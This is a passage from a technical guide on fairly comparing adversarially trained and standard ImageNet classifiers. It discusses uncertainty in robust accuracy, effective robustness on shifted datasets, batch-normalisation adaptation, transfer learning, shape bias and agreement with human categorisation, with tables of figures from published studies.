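$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \frac{d}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs, d is the share of images on which the models disagree and n is the number of images. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose σ is 0.5 points and the models disagree on 20% of images. The 95% interval for the difference is then ±1.9 points with 5,000 images and ±1.4 with 50,000. Even with unlimited images, it would still be about ±1.4.

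Three runs of each method, with different training seeds, would reduce the uncertainty from training to about ±0.8 points. Repeating the attack with new seeds on the same checkpoint doesn't measure this variation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so the researcher should publish every result instead of just the average.

### Average-case robustness

Some users care less about a deliberate attacker than about random disturbances. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model stays correct when an image is changed at random, following a stated distribution. If one in a thousand of these changes fools the model, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9%, but its worst-case robustness is zero. Random samples estimate probabilistic robustness directly, so the result doesn't depend on how well an attack finds changes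 that fool the model.

Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models on seven datasets, including ImageNet-50 but not the full ImageNet. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random changes, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Methods designed for random changes kept clean accuracy higher but gave less protection against attacks. For someone who expects random disturbances, an average-case score is a useful addition to robust accuracy but can't replace it. A researcher who reports one should state the distribution and size of the random changes.

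### The minimum to report

For each comparison, the researcher should report:

- clean and robust accuracy for both models, measured on the same images, with the number of images and a list of which ones
- the norm, ε-train and every ε-test, including some limits small enough for the standard model to keep part of its accuracy
- the attack and its version, with the loss, the number and size of the steps and the number of random starts if the researcher chose them
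- any AutoAttack warning, and the results of any further attacks that followed
- a 95% interval for each accuracy, and the paired difference with its interval and the counts b and c
- the number of independent training runs behind each model, even if it is only one

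## Comparing accuracy on corrupted and shifted images

Most users of a classifier never face an attacker, but they do have photographs that are noisy, blurred or otherwise unlike ImageNet's. Such a difference between training and test images is called a distribution shift. To test whether adversarial training helps with it, a researcher runs both checkpoints on the same shifted images, without any attack, and compares their accuracy. The result depends heavily on the type of shift and on how the researcher adjusts for the adversarially trained model's lower accuracy on clean images.

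Five test sets are in common use:

| Test set | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet's own test images with 15 or more artificial corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five severities | 1,000 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected about a decade later by the original method | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and toys | 200 |
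| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 |

All of them use ImageNet's categories or a subset, so nobody has to retrain the models.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too. Raw accuracy on a shifted set therefore depends on both resistance to the shift and general classification skill, which adversarial training lowers.

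*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 percentage points, while the first loses 5.

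Their solution is to ask what accuracy a standard model with the same clean accuracy would have on the shifted set. If acc₁ is a model's clean accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set and β the prediction for a standard model, then the effective robustness of model f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a straight line to the results of 78 standard models. They first converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1−a)), because the points then lie closer to a line. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2.

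A model can have positive effective robustness and still be worse than the standard model on the shifted images. They therefore also define relative robustness, which is the accuracy of the altered model f′ on the shifted set minus that of the model f it derives from:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful training method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### A worked pair

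The results of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, make it possible to do the calculation for Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, includes 13 ordinarily trained convolutional networks, with clean accuracies from 69.6% to 84.3%. A least-squares line through their ImageNetV2 results is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta) = 0.909\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.473$$

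In ARES-Bench, the robust ResNet-50 has 64.2% clean accuracy, a logit of 0.584. The line gives a logit of 0.909 × 0.584 − 0.473 = 0.058 for ImageNetV2, or 51.4% accuracy. The model's actual accuracy there is also 51.4%, so its effective robustness is zero. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for three other sets. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints.

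| Test set | Standard ResNet-50: actual / predicted (%) | ρ | Robust ResNet-50: actual / predicted (%) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 / 63.9 | −0.6 | 51.4 / 51.4 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 / 16.5 | +1.4 | 8.5 / 8.8 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 / 35.5 | −0.1 | 38.3 / 20.3 | +18.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 / 23.5 | −0.5 | 20.9 / 11.7 | +9.2 |

On new photographs, the robust model does about as well as its clean accuracy predicts. On renditions and sketches, it does far better than predicted, but it beats the standard model only on renditions. On ImageNet-Sketch, its relative robustness is −2.1 points.

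These predictions are rough because the robust model's clean accuracy is 5.4 points below the weakest network used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues' fit has no such gap because it includes AlexNet, an early network with 56.5% clean accuracy. They report an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of +0.53 points for MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 and −0.77 points for PyTorch's standard ResNet-50.

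That 1.30-point difference is weak evidence of a benefit. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±1 point. Effective robustness also varies between ordinary training runs, ranging from −0.77 to +0.31 across four ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues list with clean accuracies between 75.7% and 76.2%. The robust model also remains well over 10 points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNetV2.

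### What happened across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained ones from several groups, in 213 conditions. Adversarial training gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs. A model's resistance to PGD attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Adversarially trained models did better on video. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model fails if it misclassifies a frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points on this set and 4.9 on a second video set, YTBB-Robust. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ by small changes, somewhat as an adversarial example differs from its original. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate than the standard one, by an average of 8.5 points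 on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. That network also had extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals, so the gain isn't due to adversarial training alone.

### The same ResNet-50 with different training

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, remove differences in architecture by testing 48 models that are all unmodified ResNet-50s. None of the 48 had outside training data, and all received images through the same preprocessing. The models include Salman and colleagues' whole series, which allows a direct comparison with the ε = 0 model. Accuracy is in per cent:

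| ε-train (ℓ∞) | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8 | 63.7 | 40.9 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 24.7 |
| 1/255 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 24.5 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| 4/255 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 21.9 |
| 8/255 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 18.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls almost exactly in step with clean accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet-C also falls with each increase in ε, but more slowly. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rises by 5.2 points up to ε = 1/255, then declines until the 8/255 model is slightly worse than the standard one. Accuracy on sketches rises less and starts falling earlier. Whether adversarial training appears to help with renditions therefore depends on which model is tested.

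The comparison also depends on how the standard model was trained. On ImageNet-R, the robust model at ε = 4/255 is 3.2 points ahead of its ε = 0 counterpart, but timm's A1 ResNet-50, which had no adversarial training, scores higher than both at 40.6%. A1 is therefore also worth considering for classifying drawings.

Models trained with augmentation designed for shifted images are also worth considering. A ResNet-50 trained with two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has the same 75.8% clean accuracy as the ε = 0 model. It reaches 59.5% on ImageNet-C, 46.8% on ImageNet-R and 32.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, all well above the scores of every adversarially trained model in the table. However, it is less robust to deliberate attacks, scoring 40.4% under a PGD attack with a limit of only 0.5/255, compared with 61.2% for the model trained at 4/255.

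Across all 48 models, Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy under this PGD attack did not correlate with most of the other tests. Clean accuracy correlated much more strongly, averaging 0.79 across the other tests when PGD and a set of artificially stylised images were excluded. They note that their adversarially trained models all share one training recipe, so patterns among them may not hold for other recipes.

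### Noise and fog have different effects

An average over ImageNet-C can hide opposite effects on different corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that PGD-trained models lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as reduced contrast. Low frequencies are gradual variations across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Random noise mostly adds high frequencies, blur removes them, and fog mainly changes the low ones.

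Gavrikov and Keuper measured how much the networks depend on low and high frequencies by testing them on images that kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies. Averaged over these four cutoffs, the ε = 0 model kept 62% of its clean accuracy, while the model trained at ε = 4/255 kept 75%. Attacks on ImageNet models mainly alter high frequencies, so adversarial training makes a network rely less on those frequencies. The network should then lose less accuracy when noise or blur damages fine detail, but it gains no protection when fog or low contrast weakens the broad structure it now depends on.

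Taori and colleagues' correlations fit this explanation. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on neighbouring video frames correlated positively with effective robustness to JPEG compression (+0.80) and robustness to Gaussian noise (+0.71), but negatively with robustness to fog (−0.64) and reduced contrast (−0.61). Adversarially trained models were among the most robust on the video frames, so they probably account for much of this pattern.

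Averaged over the corruptions that Taori and colleagues used, MadryLab's robust 4/255 model scores 32.4% and PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 scores 41.6%. A small ShuffleNet with 60.6% clean accuracy, close to the robust model's 62.4%, scores only 23.6%. The robust model therefore does well on corrupted images for its clean accuracy, but the standard ResNet-50 labels more of them correctly.

A researcher should therefore report noise, blur, weather and digital effects separately. Otherwise the result depends on the mix of corruptions, and a benchmark with more kinds of noise will favour the adversarially trained model. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage at a given strength of shift may disappear when the shift is even slightly stronger. ImageNet-C has five severities, so the researcher can plot accuracy against severity for each type of corruption.

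The images in the public copy of ImageNet-C were saved as JPEGs after being corrupted, and this compression can noticeably change accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore tested many corruptions both with the public files and by applying the corruptions in memory, without the compression. Either version is acceptable if both models are tested on the same one.

### Does robustness to attacks reduce robustness to shifts?

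Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an "inherent tradeoff" between adversarial and natural robustness within an architecture, meaning that a model which gains one loses some of the other. They tested 55 models on three sets similar to ImageNet's original test images and seven shifted sets. Their own adversarial training used ℓ∞ 4/255 and three PGD steps. The table gives the robust model's score minus that of the ordinarily trained model of the same architecture, in points:

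| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | −9.8 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | −10.3 | −6.9 | −8.0 | −1.2 |
| ObjectNet | −8.8 | −7.0 | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-C | −8.0 | −6.3 | −14.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-A | +2.5 | −1.0 | −27.2 | −2.5 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.9 | +6.7 | +5.9 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −1.2 | +2.0 | +5.0 | +12.0 |

The adversarially trained models in the table do worse than the standard ones on new photographs, and the convolutional ones also do worse on corrupted images. But all four do better on renditions, and three do better on sketches. "Inherent" is therefore too strong a word for the trade-off between adversarial robustness and natural robustness as a whole.

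The overall score also exaggerates the loss of natural robustness, because it averages all ten sets, including ImageNet's own test images and two closely related sets. Lower clean accuracy therefore counts as lower natural robustness. With adversarial training, ResNet-152's overall score falls 2.2 points, from 38.0 to 35.8. Averaging only the seven shifted sets reduces the drop to 0.7 points. For ResNet-50, the same change reduces the drop from 3.9 points to 1.4.

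The ViT-B column can't show whether adversarial training helps transformers with shifted images, because neither standard model is a clean match for the robust one. The ordinarily trained ViT-B averages 19.9 over the seven shifted sets, compared with 25.2 for the adversarially trained model, but it reaches only 75.8% clean accuracy and was probably badly trained for its architecture. A standard ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k reaches 84.6% clean accuracy and beats the robust model on all ten sets, but it had more data.

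For ImageNet-C, Liu and colleagues report 1 minus the mean corruption error, not accuracy. The mean corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's before averaging. Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 scores 14.9 on this scale, while Gavrikov and Keuper report 33.7% accuracy for it. A researcher who combined figures from the two studies could mistake this gap of almost 19 points for a difference between models.

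### When the prediction fails

Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single line when plotted against clean accuracy. The dataset includes only images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, so models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that point ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's clean accuracy.

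This selection also makes the usual standard ResNet-50 a poor baseline for ImageNet-A. Gavrikov and Keuper's baseline, trained with the original recipe, scores 0.03%, presumably because the collectors chose the pictures using the same weights or very similar ones. Salman and colleagues' model trained at 4/255 scores 2.29%, but their ε = 0 model scores 1.85%, so nearly all the improvement over 0.03% comes from using different weights. The remaining 0.44 points could be due to chance.

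Even on better-behaved sets, the prediction depends on which standard models the researcher includes. The line through Liu and colleagues' 13 networks gives MadryLab's robust ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 0.0 points on ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues found +0.53. That difference doesn't matter for an effect of 18 points, but it could change the sign of a small one. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that architecture may also affect the prediction. The researcher should therefore name the standard models used to fit the line and include some with clean accuracy as low as the robust model's.

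Differences in training data are a more basic problem, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses. Effective robustness calculations usually treat ImageNet accuracy as a measure of how well a model does on images like those it was trained on. But the ImageNet test set is somewhat shifted for a model trained on web images. Those images may also include many drawings, so a good result on ImageNet-R may reflect familiarity with drawings rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

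Extra data can raise accuracy on shifted images more than adversarial training does. Liu and colleagues found that pre-training a standard ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k raised its ImageNet-R accuracy by 10.7 points, while adversarial training raised it by 5.9. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R among models trained with extra data, but didn't know how many renditions that data contained. Comparing a robust model trained on web images, such as AdvXL, with a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of adversarial training.

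### Batch-normalisation statistics

A ResNet-50 can also lose accuracy on noisy images because its batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations measured during training. Suppose one internal signal had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 during training, but noise in the test images raises the standard deviation to 2. The network still divides by 1, so the later layers receive values twice as spread out as those they were trained on.

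The remedy is to re-estimate the mean and variance from the test images, which requires no labels and no change to the weights. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that a few images, such as 32, were enough. On ImageNet-C, re-estimation raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 48.7% and that of the best corruption-resistant models from 58.1% to 63.3%.

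With few test images, the new estimates are noisy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore uses the training statistics as a starting point and adjusts them with each test batch. A simple way to do this is a weighted average. If μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t the mean of n test images and N the weight given to the stored value, the network uses

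$$\bar\mu = \frac{N\mu_s + n\mu_t}{N+n}$$

and treats the variance in the same way. Setting N to 0 ignores the training statistics, and a very large N leaves the network almost unchanged.

The standard ResNet-50's 9.5-point gain is larger than the 7.2-point gap between Salman and colleagues' ε = 0 and 4/255 models on ImageNet-C. If a researcher adjusted only the robust model and it gained as much, it would appear more accurate than the standard one. Adjusting only the standard model would more than double the gap. A fair comparison therefore requires the same adjustment for both models, with the same test images, batch size and N.

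The gain may still differ between the two models. Benz and colleagues' 58.1% models were probably not adversarially trained, since none of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested exceeds about 42% on ImageNet-C. We therefore can't tell from their results how much an adversarially trained model would gain. The researcher should report both models with and without the adjustment, and make the same comparison on unmodified images. If the adjustment also improves an adversarially trained model on unmodified images, the model's stored averages were unsuitable even for ordinary photographs, perhaps because they were computed from attacked images.

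The adjusted test also measures something different, because each prediction now depends on the other images in the batch. It suits a user who processes many pictures from the same noisy camera, but not one who classifies single pictures from many sources. Each batch should mix categories, because a batch of only goldfish would shift the averages for reasons unrelated to noise. The adjustment isn't available for ViT or ConvNeXt, which compute their statistics separately for each image, so a report comparing either with a ResNet-50 should include the ResNet's unadjusted result.

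## Comparing transfer, shape bias and agreement with people

Researchers also use released pairs of checkpoints to argue that adversarial training gives a network features that are better or closer to those people use. A feature is a pattern that part of the network responds to, such as a stripe or the outline of a wing. They test this by adapting both networks to a new task, showing them pictures whose shape and texture conflict, or comparing their answers with people's. Differences in training recipe, the choice of ε and the choice of test images can bias any of these tests.

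### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on ImageNet to another dataset, either by freezing the network and training only a new final layer or by retraining all the weights. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues used both methods on 12 datasets, starting from the ImageNet networks they had trained with one recipe.

"Frozen" is slightly misleading here. The weights stayed fixed, but batch normalisation kept updating its stored means and variances, so both networks adapted somewhat to each new dataset. Fixing those statistics as well may give different results.

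The table compares the standard ResNet-50 with the one trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3. For the last two columns, the researchers first shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset | Frozen, ε = 0 | Frozen, ε = 3 | Retrained, ε = 0 | Retrained, ε = 3 | Frozen, shrunk images, ε = 0 | Frozen, shrunk images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 97.20 | 98.15 | 79.63 | 94.81 |
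| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 79.43 | 85.02 | 87.26 | 58.01 | 79.50 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.32 | 85.62 | 83.66 | 15.87 | 28.59 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.35 | 37.10 | 73.38 | 71.71 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95 | 87.43 | 93.42 | 91.79 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.21 | 75.42 | 84.19 | 80.15 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 40.34 | 90.97 | 89.85 | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 59.59 | 75.09 | 70.00 | 41.28 | 43.83 |
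| Flowers | 91.28 | 86.49 | 96.65 | 94.62 | 66.65 | 78.31 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 87.57 | 86.97 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 93.49 | 89.41 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69 | 49.30 | 62.24 | 59.27 | 23.62 | 33.90 |

At full resolution, the frozen robust network scores 15.16 points higher than the standard one on CIFAR-10 but 11.25 points lower on Birdsnap, and it does worse on nine of the 12 datasets. With full retraining, it does better only on the two CIFAR datasets.

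Salman and colleagues still conclude that robust networks match or improve on standard ones, because they chose the best ε separately for each dataset. With the best of nine ε values, the frozen ResNet-50 beats its standard counterpart on 11 datasets and the retrained one does so on eight. For datasets other than CIFAR, the best ε was usually far below 3. A user who downloads a robust checkpoint with a large ε, perhaps because it resists attacks well, shouldn't expect the same benefit.

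Their summary also favors the robust networks because it picks their best score from more candidates. The standard score for each dataset is the highest among four architectures, whereas the robust score is the highest among the same four at up to nine values of ε, or as many as 36 networks. If all the networks were equally good and chance typically moved each score by half a point, the best of 36 would beat the best of four by about half a point on average. That could explain the frozen robust networks' leads on DTD (0.28 points) and Pets (0.22), but not those on CIFAR-10 (14.22) and CIFAR-100 (20.94).

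### An odd standard network

All 12 of the best robust results with frozen weights come from the widest architecture, Wide ResNet-50-4, whose standard version looks anomalous. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 increases this network's CIFAR-10 accuracy with frozen weights from 79.81% to 89.90%, but hardly changes its ImageNet accuracy, which goes from 77.91% to 78.02%. The same increase in ε changes the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the three narrower architectures by −1.58, +2.51 and −0.33 points.

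A limit this small is unlikely to have such a large effect on only one architecture. Something else probably differed between the standard wide network and the robust ones, or the standard training run was unusual. Without this architecture, the best frozen robust network still beats the best standard one on ten datasets, but the lead on Cars shrinks from 6.04 points to 2.65. On SUN397, a lead of 2.83 points becomes a deficit of 0.75.

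The same standard network also affects Salman and colleagues' finding that wider robust networks transferred increasingly well, while wider standard ones levelled off or declined. Before relying on that contrast, a researcher should train another standard Wide ResNet-50-4 and repeat the transfer tests.

### Separating robustness, accuracy and image scale

Standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so the lower accuracy of robust networks should make them transfer worse. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness have separate, opposing effects on transfer. To test this, they held ε at 3 and compared six other architectures with ImageNet accuracies from 41.03% to 66.12%. After full retraining, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy across the six robust networks, compared with 79% for the standard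 versions.

This shows that ImageNet accuracy still predicts transfer among robust networks. But the researchers could vary accuracy only by changing the architecture, so a better design may have improved both ImageNet accuracy and transfer. Training at the same ε also doesn't guarantee equal robustness. The benefit of adversarial training again depended on the dataset, with all six robust networks beating their standard versions on CIFAR-10 but losing to them on Caltech-256.

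Two of their ResNets allow a rough comparison at similar ImageNet accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 reaches 69.79% and the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1 reaches 70.43%. With frozen weights, they score 45.54% and 45.38% on Birdsnap, but 75.91% and 92.86% on CIFAR-10. The pair isn't matched, because the ResNet-50 is a larger network, but the results suggest that robustness helps with something particular to CIFAR.

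The likely reason is image size. CIFAR pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the test code enlarges them to 256 by 256 before cropping. If each original pixel becomes a block of 64 identical pixels, a difference of β in one colour value becomes

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{64\,\beta^2} = 8\beta$$

in the enlarged picture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes smaller than ε, including some that would help it tell two birds apart. After enlargement, fewer of the differences between categories fall below that limit.

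Shrinking the images tests this explanation. When every dataset is as coarse as CIFAR, the frozen robust network does better than the standard one on all 12. On Birdsnap, it leads by 9.13 points instead of trailing by 11.25. The subjects and categories are unchanged, so loss of detail must explain most of the reversal. Salman and colleagues do not treat this as final proof, since resolution is only a crude measure of how fine the useful details are.

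This makes the large CIFAR gains weaker evidence that robust networks have better features in general. The gains show that a frozen robust network performs well on enlarged low-resolution images, which is consistent with its reliance on low frequencies. When the researchers retrained the whole ResNet-50 on the shrunken images, the ε = 3 version led on only eight datasets, by at most 3.70 points.

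Gains in object detection were smaller still. On the VOC dataset, the best of 12 robust ResNet-50s raised average precision, a measure of how well a system locates objects, from 52.80 to 53.87. On the larger COCO dataset, it rose from 39.80 to 40.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across four runs. Here too, the comparison was between one standard network and several robust ones.

According to Salman and colleagues, Utrera and colleagues found at about the same time that adversarially trained networks transfer better, while Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that standard starting weights gave higher clean accuracy on new tasks. Both findings could be right, because in the ResNet-50 results, which type of network transfers better depends on ε and the dataset.

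### Shape and texture

One proposed reason that robust networks transfer better is that they rely more on shape and less on texture. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have randomised textures so that a network must rely on shape. The adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset in that comparison, so greater reliance on shape is probably not the whole explanation.

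Adversarially trained networks do rely more on shape, though. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested pairs of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,200 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones and kept only the pictures for which a network chose either the shape's category or the texture's. If it chose the shape N_s times and the texture N_t times, its shape share is

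$$\frac{N_s}{N_s+N_t}$$

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard / robust (%) | Shape share, standard / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52 / 39.83 | 26.39 / 65.32 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78 / 43.57 | 25.08 / 65.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 / 57.90 | 22.20 / 70.36 |

Each share is based on at least 669 pictures, so its 95% interval is no wider than about ±4 points. Sampling error can't explain differences of 39 to 48 points, but the standard and robust models in each pair aren't fully matched. Chen and colleagues downloaded the standard models from PyTorch and trained the robust ones with MadryLab's library at an ℓ2 limit of 3. Their adversarial recipe has the same batch size, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule as PyTorch's original ResNet-50 recipe, so the ResNet-50 pair is reasonably close. They give no recipe for the standard AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

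The robust ResNet-50 may well be the same file as the ℓ2 checkpoint MadryLab released, since both have a clean accuracy of 57.90%. If so, the 90-epoch recipe could be the missing training record for MadryLab's checkpoint, or it could apply only to the other two networks.

These uncertainties cast doubt on the exact size of the effect, but probably not on its direction. Other changes in training can alter shape bias. Chen and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet had a shape share of 81.37%, which fell to about 20% after further training on ordinary ImageNet. Running the same test on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s from ε = 0 upwards would better isolate the effect of adversarial training, because those networks share a recipe.

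For a second set of tests, Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both networks in a pair had labelled correctly. Both networks therefore started from 100% accuracy, which removes the accuracy gap but favours pictures that are easy for the weaker network. They then cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them. The standard ResNet-50 still labelled 58.04% correctly, compared with 34.46% for the robust one. On plain silhouettes, the robust network labelled 22.30% correctly, compared with 3.95% for the standard one.

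Shape bias didn't help consistently on altered images. The robust ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet did worse than their standard versions on corrupted images, although the robust AlexNet did better (44.94% against 35.06%). The text reports that robust networks did better on all three kinds of texture-poor images, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylised images (12.54% against 13.74%).

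The networks' inner layers don't clearly look more human-like either. Chen and colleagues matched each unit to the labelled concept it detected best. The robust GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors than the standard one and 20% fewer object detectors. In the robust AlexNet, the texture detectors mattered about as much for recognising shapes as for recognising textures. A network's final answers can thus favour shape even when many of its units detect simple textures and colours.

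### Images that divide robust classifiers

Shape bias is only one way in which a network can resemble people. For a more direct test, the 2026 study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* asked whether robust classifiers and people put the same pictures in the same categories. Reznik and colleagues created 1,008 images that divided pairs of robust classifiers. They used BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searched for numbers that made

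$$-\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x)$$

as small as possible. Here f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to category A, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to B. A low value means that one classifier confidently sees, say, a lion, while the other sees a race car in the same picture.

The researchers paired four classifiers in all six possible ways and used eight categories. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, choosing between two categories and stating how certain they were, and each picture received ten answers. On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of choices. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

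The "near chance" result shows that none of the four classifiers agreed with people much more than the others did, but not that robust classifiers' choices are random. The two classifiers being compared always disagree, so each participant's answer matches exactly one of them. If people sided with one classifier 60% of the time, the other would score 40%. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however people answered. An individual classifier could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where one classifier's preferences determined people's choices, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

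Results for classifiers that had no part in making an image are easier to interpret. The four classifiers scored 64.6% to 72.0% on images designed to make other pairs disagree. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust models from RobustBench on all the images. On average, these models agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Among the 17 models, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD significantly predicted agreement with people.

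This is good evidence that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. But it can't show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to people, because the study has no control group of standard classifiers. A standard classifier might have scored 60% or 75% on the same images. Because the robust models also differ in training recipe, Reznik and colleagues make no claims about why some agree with people more than others.

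Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made images that robust and non-robust classifiers would label differently, and found that people tended to agree with the robust classifier. The classifiers were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for ImageNet.

### What people recognise in a network's metamers

Some studies of ImageNet models do include standard networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognise images that a network treats as equivalent. They started from random noise x′ and adjusted it until one layer h of the network responded almost as it did to a photograph x, by minimising

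$$\frac{\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The result is called a model metamer. The network gives it the same label as the photograph because the later layers receive nearly the same signals from both. If the network discards only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer too. But participants choosing among 16 categories could rarely recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks, and many of these metamers looked like noise.

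Adversarial training made the metamers of both ResNet-50 and AlexNet easier for people to recognise, in experiments with 20 participants each. As a control, Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. This didn't bring the same improvement, so the benefit doesn't come from training on just any slightly altered images. Making a standard AlexNet's metamers smoother also helped people recognise them, but less than adversarial training did, so smoothness doesn't fully explain the improvement.

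Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Across 26 visual models, robustness correlated with metamer recognisability at 0.73, but mainly because adversarially trained models scored higher on both than the others. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues infer that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable. Training on Stylized ImageNet increases shape bias but didn't make metamers more recognisable, so shape bias probably isn't the explanation.

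Reznik and colleagues also cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) as evidence that images optimised to change a robust network's response can influence people's judgments. This requires only that people and the network respond alike to some changes. They may still disagree about many other images, as the experiment with divided classifiers shows.

### Controlling neurons in monkeys

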